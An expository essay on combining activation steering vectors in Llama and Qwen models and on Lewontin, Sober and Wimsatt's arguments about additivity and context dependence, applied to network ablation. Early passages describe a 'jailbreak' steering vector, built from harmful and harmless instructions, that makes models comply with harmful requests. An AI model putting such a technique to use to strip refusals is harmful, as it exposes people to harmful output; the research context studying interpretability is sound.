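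They made steering vectors for three properties in two Llama and two Qwen models. The language vectors came from the difference between activations on English texts and on texts in nine other languages. The "jailbreak" vector, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, came from harmful and harmless instructions. The conciseness vector came from instructions with and without a request for brevity. They recorded activations at the end of the instruction and scaled each vector to length 1, so that only the steering strength set the size of the change.

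The right steering strength depended on the layer. Language steering failed at the latest layer tested, whatever the strength, and worked best at an early one. Jailbreak and conciseness vectors worked best nearer the middle. The team then added each vector at its best layer and compared the results with those of written instructions. They combined the scores for each property and for relevance in a way that penalised a low score on any of them.

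Combining language and jailbreak vectors beat written instructions on average in all four models. Combining language and conciseness vectors generally did worse than instructions, and the results varied more between languages. Kang and colleagues attribute this difference to cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). The language and jailbreak vectors were almost orthogonal, while the language and conciseness vectors had a slight positive similarity in later layers.

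Similarity matters most directly when a researcher adds both vectors at one layer. If each has length 1, their strengths are *α*₁ and *α*₂, and their cosine similarity is *c*, the total movement along the first vector is

*α*₁ + *c* × *α*₂

Adding two unit-length steering vectors, each at strength 6, moves the activation along the first vector by 6 if the vectors are orthogonal, 7.8 if their cosine similarity *c* is 0.3, and 4.2 if *c* is −0.3. So the second vector changes the dose of the first unless *c* is 0.

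The evidence that similarity explains the two results is modest. Kang and colleagues added the vectors at early and middle layers, but the similarity between the language and conciseness vectors appeared in later layers. It was also higher for languages that the models split into more tokens, so it may reflect text length. The two comparisons also differ in difficulty. Models often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to, so prompting was a weak baseline for jailbreak steering, but models can usually follow a request to be brief. Results for individual languages give more direct support. In one Qwen model, adding the jailbreak vector worsened language steering only for German and Russian, whose vectors were the most similar to it in late layers. The team regards its conclusion that orthogonality may be required as a conjecture with preliminary support.

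Orthogonal steering vectors don't always have independent effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits, including autonomy and persistence. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait also changed others. *PERSONA* (2026) found that a vector for nervousness also raised carelessness, but only by 18% as much, which is small enough for many uses. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for the same two traits can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

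Another way to test whether steering vectors add is to build a vector for a combination of traits and compare it with the vectors for the individual traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 pairs of personality traits in three models. The two single-trait vectors reproduced the joint vector better than vectors for unrelated traits did, but left a substantial part unexplained. Some of that remainder may be noise, because each vector came from only 20 fictional characters. Zai and colleagues leave open whether the reconstructed vector would change behaviour as the joint vector does.

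### Strengths that depend on the context

If the best strength depends on the context, a researcher can let it vary. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep each steering vector fixed but calculate its strength from the network's current activations:

*α* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The formula, called a gate, is a weighted sum of the activations *h*, with weights *w*, plus a constant *b*. Training sets *w* and *b* but leaves the network and the vectors unchanged. The gates act at every layer.

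The team tested 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, in nine models. The scores run from 0 to 100, and a low score for the language, the behaviour or the relevance of the answer lowers the total sharply:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
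| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

The low score for constant strengths is consistent with Kang and colleagues' success with language and jailbreak vectors, because the constant method here adds each vector at every layer with the same strength, whereas they chose one layer for each vector.

Training the gates together gives a gain of 17.7 points over training them separately. This is evidence that the interventions interact, since both methods use the same vectors, which have low cosine similarity. Part of the gain may instead come from the example texts used in joint training. These texts show both properties, so the gates may also learn to handle that combination as a task.

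In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates had the same sign 71% of the time when trained separately and 39% when trained jointly, although joint training tended to make them act more strongly at the same moments. The strength that works for one vector therefore depends on how the other is applied.

Steering with gates also reduced accuracy less than steering at constant strength. In two Llama models, average accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two vectors at constant strength.

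### Control vectors of equal size in two models

Researchers have to build steering vectors separately for each model, so they compare models by checking whether the same method works the same way in each. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one of their two models tended to be easy to steer in the other. But a similar average effect in two models may have different causes.

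Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether such effects depend on the vector's direction or whether any large vector would produce them. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new question. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the model could no longer learn the task from them. They built a vector by averaging the outputs of attention heads that helped with the task on correct prompts, then added it on shuffled prompts to see whether it restored the right answer.

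They then rescaled other vectors to the same size and added those instead. Scores are relative to the improvement from inserting the correct prompt's activations at every later layer, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means an equal improvement:

| Vector added | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Built for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Built for a different task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
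| Difference between correct and shuffled versions of the same prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average of such differences on other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Random | −0.316 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the vector built for the task had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task did at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the past-tense vector's success is no evidence that it represents the past tense. A random vector did worse, so direction matters in Qwen too, but much less specifically than in Llama. Each model had its own task, layer and strength, chosen because steering worked there, so the contrast may come from any of these rather than from a general difference between the models.

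The steering vectors were also far larger than the typical difference between a model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts, by a factor of 26 in Llama and 77 in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to match this natural difference, the effects fell to 0.017 and 0.007. Inserting the correct prompt's activations at that single layer also had almost no effect. Steering therefore did not simply return the network to the state the correct prompt produces.

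### What a successful average effect says about a vector

A positive average effect shows that a vector, at a particular layer and strength, made the behaviour more likely on average for prompts like those in the test. Results for individual prompts can also show how often the vector fails. Claiming that the vector represents honesty or Spanish requires more evidence, because many vectors can raise the same score. The seven construction methods that Braun and colleagues tested performed similarly, but the cosine similarity between vectors built from the same samples ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

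One way to test a claim about meaning is to change what the meaning implies. Shih and colleagues used prompts that assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and then swapped the labels. A vector that favoured the correct answer should raise the first label when that label is correct and lower it when the second one is. The table gives the change in the model's score for the first label minus its score for the second, worked out from the averages that Shih and colleagues report:

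| | First label correct | Second label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented vector that favours the correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Vectors in Qwen | −1.41 | −0.78 |
| Vectors in Llama | −0.03 | +0.48 |

In Qwen, the vectors pushed towards the second label in both cases. In Llama, they had almost no effect when the first label was correct and favoured that label when it was wrong. Without steering, the models followed the assigned labels on 93.3% and 70.3% of the pairs, so they could usually use the new assignment even though the vectors' effects did not follow it.

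Researchers can make stronger claims when they know how the network should use the information. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of moves between eight states and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of the current state without changing the written text. If later layers use that representation as the state, the next move should start from the edited state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% after comparable edits elsewhere in the activations. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

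In the first version of the task, a steering vector produced the desired next state 64.3% of the time. This does not show that it changed the same representation, because at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations that held the state. Shih and colleagues could not rule out that later layers convert the rest into a change of state.

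## What context dependence does to an explanation

The average effect of a steering vector or an allele can hide opposite effects in different contexts. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such averages explain anything. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) argued that dividing up a trait's variance does not divide up its causes.

He was arguing most directly against the belief that heritability indicates how much a treatment or a better environment could achieve. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely when the environment does, as phenylketonuria does with a change of diet. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, discuss the paper alongside his other work against biological determinism, roughly the view that genes fix the differences between people.

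### Lewontin's argument

Lewontin argues that if several causes interact to produce a single outcome, nobody can say how much of it each one produced. In his example, if two men build a wall and both lay bricks, the number each man lays is a fair measure of his contribution. But if one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't show how much each man contributed.

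Suppose two men build a wall, one laying 300 bricks and the other 200. The wall would lose 300 bricks without the first man and 200 without the second, so the two losses add up to the whole wall. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, removing either man leaves no wall, and the losses add up to two walls. The trait that needs both A and B is like the second case, because losing either one removes the whole trait.

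Geneticists avoid this difficulty by changing the question. They ask how much of the variation in height within a population comes from genetic differences, not how much of one person's height comes from genes. To answer, they write each individual's deviation from the population mean as a sum:

*Y* − *μ* = (*G* − *μ*) + (*E* − *μ*) + *GE* + *e*

Here *Y* is the individual's trait value, *μ* is the population mean, *G* is the mean of everyone with the same genotype, and *E* is the mean of everyone in the same environment. *GE* is the remaining deviation shared by individuals with that combination of genotype and environment, and *e* covers everything else, such as measurement error.

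Lewontin objects that this equation is true by definition. *GE* and *e* absorb whatever the other terms leave over, so the equation balances however genes and environments act. The terms are also in units of the trait, not of temperature or nutrition, so a small environmental term could mean that the environment hardly varies, or that it varies widely and the organisms barely respond.

The terms also depend on how common each genotype and environment is, because *G* is an average over the environments in which the population happens to live. Suppose that two genotypes are equally common and have these invented trait values:

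| | Cold (10% of organisms) | Mild (80%) | Hot (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Genotype 2** | 16 | 10 | 4 |

Both genotypes average 10, so genotype accounts for none of the total variance of 3.6. Environment and interaction each account for half. If every organism lived in the mild environment, the variance would fall to zero, but if they all lived in the hot one, it would rise to 9, all of it from genotype. Genotype's share of the original variance therefore doesn't predict the variance in a single environment. Lewontin criticises the psychologist Arthur Jensen for describing genetic variance as the amount that would remain if the environment were constant.

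Anyone who wants to change a trait needs to know how each genotype would respond to a new environment. That information is in the norm of reaction, not in the variance shares. Lewontin concludes that an analysis of variance describes one population at one time and can't guide intervention in general.

He allows one exception. If the effects of genotype and environment add, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so the mix of environments no longer matters. He therefore examines four reasons that people give for assuming additivity:

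- **Simplicity.** Some consider additivity the simplest hypothesis when there is no evidence either way. Lewontin calls this a prejudice about how the world divides into parts.
- **Approximation.** A sum may be a good first approximation, as the first terms of a Taylor series are. But such a series is accurate only near the point of expansion, which here is the population mean.
- **Small interactions.** Researchers may find little interaction when they look for it. Lewontin replies that they usually look at a narrow range of environments.
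- **Convenience.** The assumption may suit a conclusion someone has already reached. His example is a graph by Jensen in which the lines for IQ never cross, for which Lewontin says there was no evidence.

The objection to small interactions resembles Huang and Mackay's objection to inferring additive gene action from additive variance. It is weaker when researchers test additivity directly by predicting combinations they left out of the fitting. If the sum predicts those combinations well, additivity within the tested range is a finding rather than an assumption, although Lewontin's warning still applies outside that range.

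Actual norms of reaction were hard to find in 1974. Lewontin replotted Dobzhansky and Spassky's measurements of how many fruit fly larvae survived at three temperatures. Each line represents flies with two identical copies of one chromosome from a natural population. A few kinds survived poorly at every temperature, but survival in most varied with temperature, and many lines crossed. Wild flies rarely have two identical copies of a whole chromosome, so their lines may cross less often.

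### Variance shares as claims about one population

A defender of variance shares can accept most of this argument and make a narrower claim. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) describes the usual position that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment for one individual's trait, but one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population. If every organism in the table above lives in the hot environment, genotype causes all of the variation. This claim is causal because turning genotype 2 organisms into genotype 1 would raise their value from 4 to 10 and remove the variation.

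The reply partly succeeds, because it is sensible to ask why the members of a particular population differ, and a share of variance can answer that question. But the share doesn't show how the cause produces the outcome. Lewontin imagines a case in which genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and those who face discrimination earn less. An analysis of variance would find that economic success is heritable. Genetic differences do contribute to income differences in that population, but they would no longer do so if employers stopped discriminating.

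Variance is also a doubtful measure of how strongly a cause acts. Suppose two alleles at different loci each add 1 to a trait in a haploid population, and half the population carries the first allele while 1% carries the second. The first locus contributes about 25 times as much variance as the second (0.25 versus 0.0099), although both alleles have the same effect on their carriers. Northcott extends Lewontin's critique and considers the analysis of variance poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes.

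Norms of reaction also have limits. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors. Showing that crop varieties yield differently at different locations does not identify what in the soil, weather or genes is responsible. Likewise, the experiment with the same mice in three laboratories produced norms of reaction but did not identify which laboratory conditions mattered.

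### Averaging over genetic contexts

If an allele helps in some genetic contexts and harms in others, does it have an effect at all? The standard example is the allele that causes sickle-cell disease. People with two copies develop the disease, while people with one copy have considerable protection against severe malaria. Suppose that in a region with malaria, the fitness of people with no copies is 0.9, with one copy 1.0 and with two copies 0.2. The average fitness of each allele, taken over the people who carry it, then depends on how common the sickle allele is:

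| Frequency of the sickle allele | Average fitness of the ordinary allele | Average fitness of the sickle allele |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.960 |
| 11.1% | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| 30% | 0.930 | 0.760 |

These averages correctly predict that the sickle allele will spread when rare, decline when common, and remain stable at a frequency of about 11.1%. At that frequency neither allele has an advantage, although people with different genotypes still survive at very different rates.

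Lewontin and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1982 that such averages are artefacts of arithmetic. They accepted that the averages predict changes in allele frequency but denied that they identify causes. On their view, selection favours a gene as such only if it plays the same causal role across contexts. In the sickle-cell case, selection acts on pairs of alleles.

This view rests on a demanding idea of what counts as a cause in a population. In *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Sober and Papineau discuss a theory in which smoking is a positive causal factor for heart attacks only if it raises everyone's risk. A weaker version requires that it raise at least one person's risk and lower nobody's.

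The modest version requires only that an allele's effect always have the same direction. An allele passes if its effect changes only in size, even if it has no effect without a partner. It fails if its effect changes direction, as in sign epistasis. The sickle allele therefore fails, but A passes in the trait that needs both A and B. No fixed share of that trait belongs to A, because attribution requires the stronger condition that an allele's effect always have the same size.

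In 1988, the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the idea that a gene's effects can depend on context. They proposed treating the other genes in an organism as part of a gene's environment. The sickle allele is then beneficial where there is malaria and the other chromosome carries the ordinary allele, and harmful where the other chromosome also carries the sickle allele. Biologists already describe ordinary traits this way. Dark wings hide a moth on a sooty tree and expose it on a pale one, but wing colour still affects survival.

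In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) rejects the broader claim by Sterelny, Kitcher and Ken Waters that they can give independent causal accounts of all selection processes in terms of genes. The sickle-cell table gives some reason to doubt that such accounts are independent, because each allele's average fitness comes from the fitness of whole genotypes.

Both sides can accept every number in the sickle-cell example but disagree about whether an effect that holds only in a stated context should count as the gene's own. Sterelny and Kitcher's proposal keeps effects well defined, but it can require a much longer description. With 20 loci and two alleles at each, any one allele has 524,288 possible haploid environments formed by the other 19 loci. An additive account needs 21 numbers, whereas a full list of effects in context may be as long as the list of genotypes.

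Context dependence lengthens an explanation more when more contexts matter. For growth on galactose in the eight-founder yeast cross, *GAL3* and the cluster of *GAL1*, *GAL7* and *GAL10* divided the strains into only three groups. A separate additive account of each group is still much shorter than a list of all genotypes.

### When a whole is the sum of its parts

The philosopher William Wimsatt approached the same problem through the organisation of systems. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions under which a property of a whole is nothing more than a sum of the properties of its parts. Mass meets all of them. They can be applied to the first two-gene example in a haploid organism, with the values 10, 12, 13 and 15, and to the trait that needs both A and B:

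| Condition | Additive trait | Trait that needs both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging similar parts leaves the whole unchanged | Met: an allele that adds 2 next to b can replace A anywhere | Not met: A and a neutral allele both add 0 next to b, but only A produces the trait next to B |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Met: the value changes by 2 or 3 | Not met: removing either allele from AB removes the trait |
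| Separating and regrouping the parts makes no difference | Met: the gains over ab total 5 whether one organism or two carry the alleles | Not met: Ab and aB organisms lack the trait, but AB has it |
| Parts neither reinforce nor inhibit each other | Met: the interaction coefficient is 0 | Not met: the interaction coefficient is 1 |

Wimsatt acknowledges that the conditions may not be fully independent, and in this example the interaction coefficient accounts for all four failures. He also allows operations other than addition where the context justifies them. Under multiplication, the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 would count as a combination of separate contributions, so the conditions don't determine which scale is right.

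A trait may also meet the conditions only temporarily. If allele A adds nothing in organisms that carry C at a third locus, the additive trait meets them only while everyone carries c. Wimsatt warns that researchers can exaggerate how additive a system is, partly by extrapolating from cases where adding works. In his genetic example, a problem with many loci can behave like a collection of single-locus problems when alleles at different loci occur nearly independently and selection is weak, but this can stop being true when selection is stronger.

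### How mechanisms explain interactions

A trait that fails these conditions may still have a complete explanation in terms of its parts. Wimsatt calls an explanation reductive if it accounts for a system's behaviour by the properties of its parts and the interactions among them. For example, an engineer can build an electronic oscillator from a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source, none of which oscillates by itself. The engineer can still use circuit theory to derive the frequency of the oscillation from the properties of the parts and how they are connected.

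Genetic interactions can be explained in the same way. In the galactose example, the foreign cluster seems to escape Gal3's control, which acts through other proteins. A biologist who knows this chain of proteins can explain why the effect of *GAL3* depends on the cluster, and an average effect of *GAL3* would add nothing to that explanation. A non-additive system can therefore still be explained reductively in Wimsatt's sense, but not as a sum of the effects of its parts.

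Wimsatt argues that if a property depends on something outside the system being studied, an explanation from the parts inside will fail, but one that includes the outside factor may succeed. For example, the damaged gene alone doesn't explain phenylketonuria, but the gene and the diet together do.

Methods that take systems apart can still mislead. Wimsatt describes early models of selection between groups of organisms that began from genes and individuals. One of their simplifying assumptions amounted to assuming that groups did not exist, so selection between groups unsurprisingly had little effect in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* notes that even if organisms consist of nothing but molecules, it does not follow that they should be studied only through their molecules. Single knockouts can also miss the effects of redundant genes.

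### What survives of an additive account

These arguments do not refute additive predictions about the same population that supplied the data. Lewontin himself accepts using variance analysis to predict the rate of selection, provided that geneticists separate additive from non-additive variance. Sober and Lewontin also grant that allele averages predict allele frequencies. Whether a sum of gene effects predicts well enough has to be measured.

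Context dependence is a much bigger problem for attribution. If two causes interact, there is no unique way to divide a single outcome between them, as the bricklayers case shows. This is true even if the interaction contributes little to the variance, because an individual may have the rare combination that matters. A geneticist can still defend a claim about what caused the differences in a stated population, or about what an allele does in a stated background, but neither kind of claim assigns an allele a fixed share of an individual's trait.

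Lewontin's argument matters most in practice when breeders and doctors apply estimates to new animals and patients, as they regularly do. He showed that a good fit in one population doesn't guarantee a good fit in another. Estimates may still transfer, and Hu and colleagues found similar average effects across ancestries for most traits. A researcher has to know or test how much the relevant contexts differ, because the variance shares from the first population don't measure this.

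### Genes and network components

The same three claims arise for neural networks, where researchers also add up effects and apply the totals to new cases. Tzanakakis and colleagues make one comparison with genetics explicit by calling interactions between rows of weights "epistasis". The wider comparison that follows is an inference from how the experiments work, not a result they report.

The average effect of a network component depends on the set of prompts, much as the average effect of a gene depends on allele frequencies. Suppose that one attention head adds 4 to a score on prompts with a repeated name and 0 on all others, while another adds 1.5 on every prompt. If 10% of the prompts repeat a name, the first head's average effect is 0.4, and the second head seems more important. If 90% do, the first head's average effect is 3.6 and it seems more important, although neither head has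 changed. A prompt is closer to an environment than to an allele, because the network's weights stay the same, but the averaging works the same way.

In a network, the closest match to an allele frequency is the rate at which a researcher ablates components at random. Suppose a network needs two components to produce an output of 1, and the researcher independently ablates each in 10% of runs. Each component is then present 90% of the time, and a sum of their separate effects explains 95% of the variance, as it does for the trait that needs both A and B at the same frequencies. If either component is enough, a sum explains only 18%, but the output is 0 in just 1% of runs, so the researcher may not notice the redundancy. At an ablation rate of 50%, a sum explains 67% in both cases. How additive a network appears therefore depends partly on the ablation rate the researcher chooses.

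The baseline in a patching experiment corresponds to the reference genotype. Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component, just as an allele's measured effect can differ when measured from ab and from AB. For some of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, choosing a baseline includes choosing which other heads are still working.

Lewontin wanted norms of reaction in place of variance shares, but he pointed out that nobody can measure them for complex human traits, because the same genotype can't grow up in many environments. Researchers can, however, copy a neural network exactly, give it thousands of prompts with and without a component, and obtain the norm of reaction, at least for those prompts.

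Researchers who study neural networks can also intervene easily and often. They can test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, whereas yeast geneticists needed robots and years of work to test millions of gene pairs. But the heads have about 2 × 10^43 possible subsets, so researchers still need a simpler model of the heads' combined effects, even though they can copy the network exactly and experiment on it easily.

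Network components also have no breeding population. The decisive reason to use additive accounts in breeding is that a parent passes on single alleles, not whole combinations, whereas a researcher copies attention heads together with the rest of the network. Natural populations also tend to have many rare alleles, which helps make their variance mostly additive, but a trained network has no such distribution unless an experimenter creates one. An additive account of a network is therefore justified only if it predicts the effects of new interventions or is simple enough to be useful.

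Choosing units is harder in networks than in genetics. Genes are not perfectly separate units, but inheritance shuffles stretches of chromosome, which lets geneticists locate the ones that matter. A network has heads, rows of weights and directions in its activations, and no process of inheritance picks out any of them. Wimsatt discusses the ecologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, a researcher can learn each part's properties by studying that part alone. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be unclear what they are. A trained network resembles an evolved system in this respect because training adjusts its weights together.

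Wimsatt suggests that researchers can draw good boundaries by choosing parts for which his conditions hold as nearly as possible. In networks, this would mean preferring components whose effects add. Erramilli's compiled networks are a small example, since the finished detector gave an additive account and its two inputs did not. This method can become circular, so a researcher who chooses components because their effects add on one set of prompts can test whether they are good units only on new prompts.

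Ablation can also put a network in a state it would never reach by itself. Replacing an activation with zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may come from the strange input rather than the missing information. Activation patching uses an activation from a real input, but its combination with the rest of the run can still be unnatural. Steering can produce even less natural states, as with the vectors that Shih and colleagues found to be far larger than natural differences between prompts.

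Lewontin discusses a related problem in genetics under the name canalisation. An organism's traits may hardly respond to genetic or environmental differences within the range of environments its species has usually met, but respond strongly outside that range. An extreme experiment can therefore reveal differences that matter little in ordinary life. If trained networks behave similarly, a large effect from an ablation is good evidence about the ablated network but weaker evidence about how the intact one produces its answers. Researchers can check this by repeating the intervention with smaller changes, or with activations the network produces on ordinary prompts.
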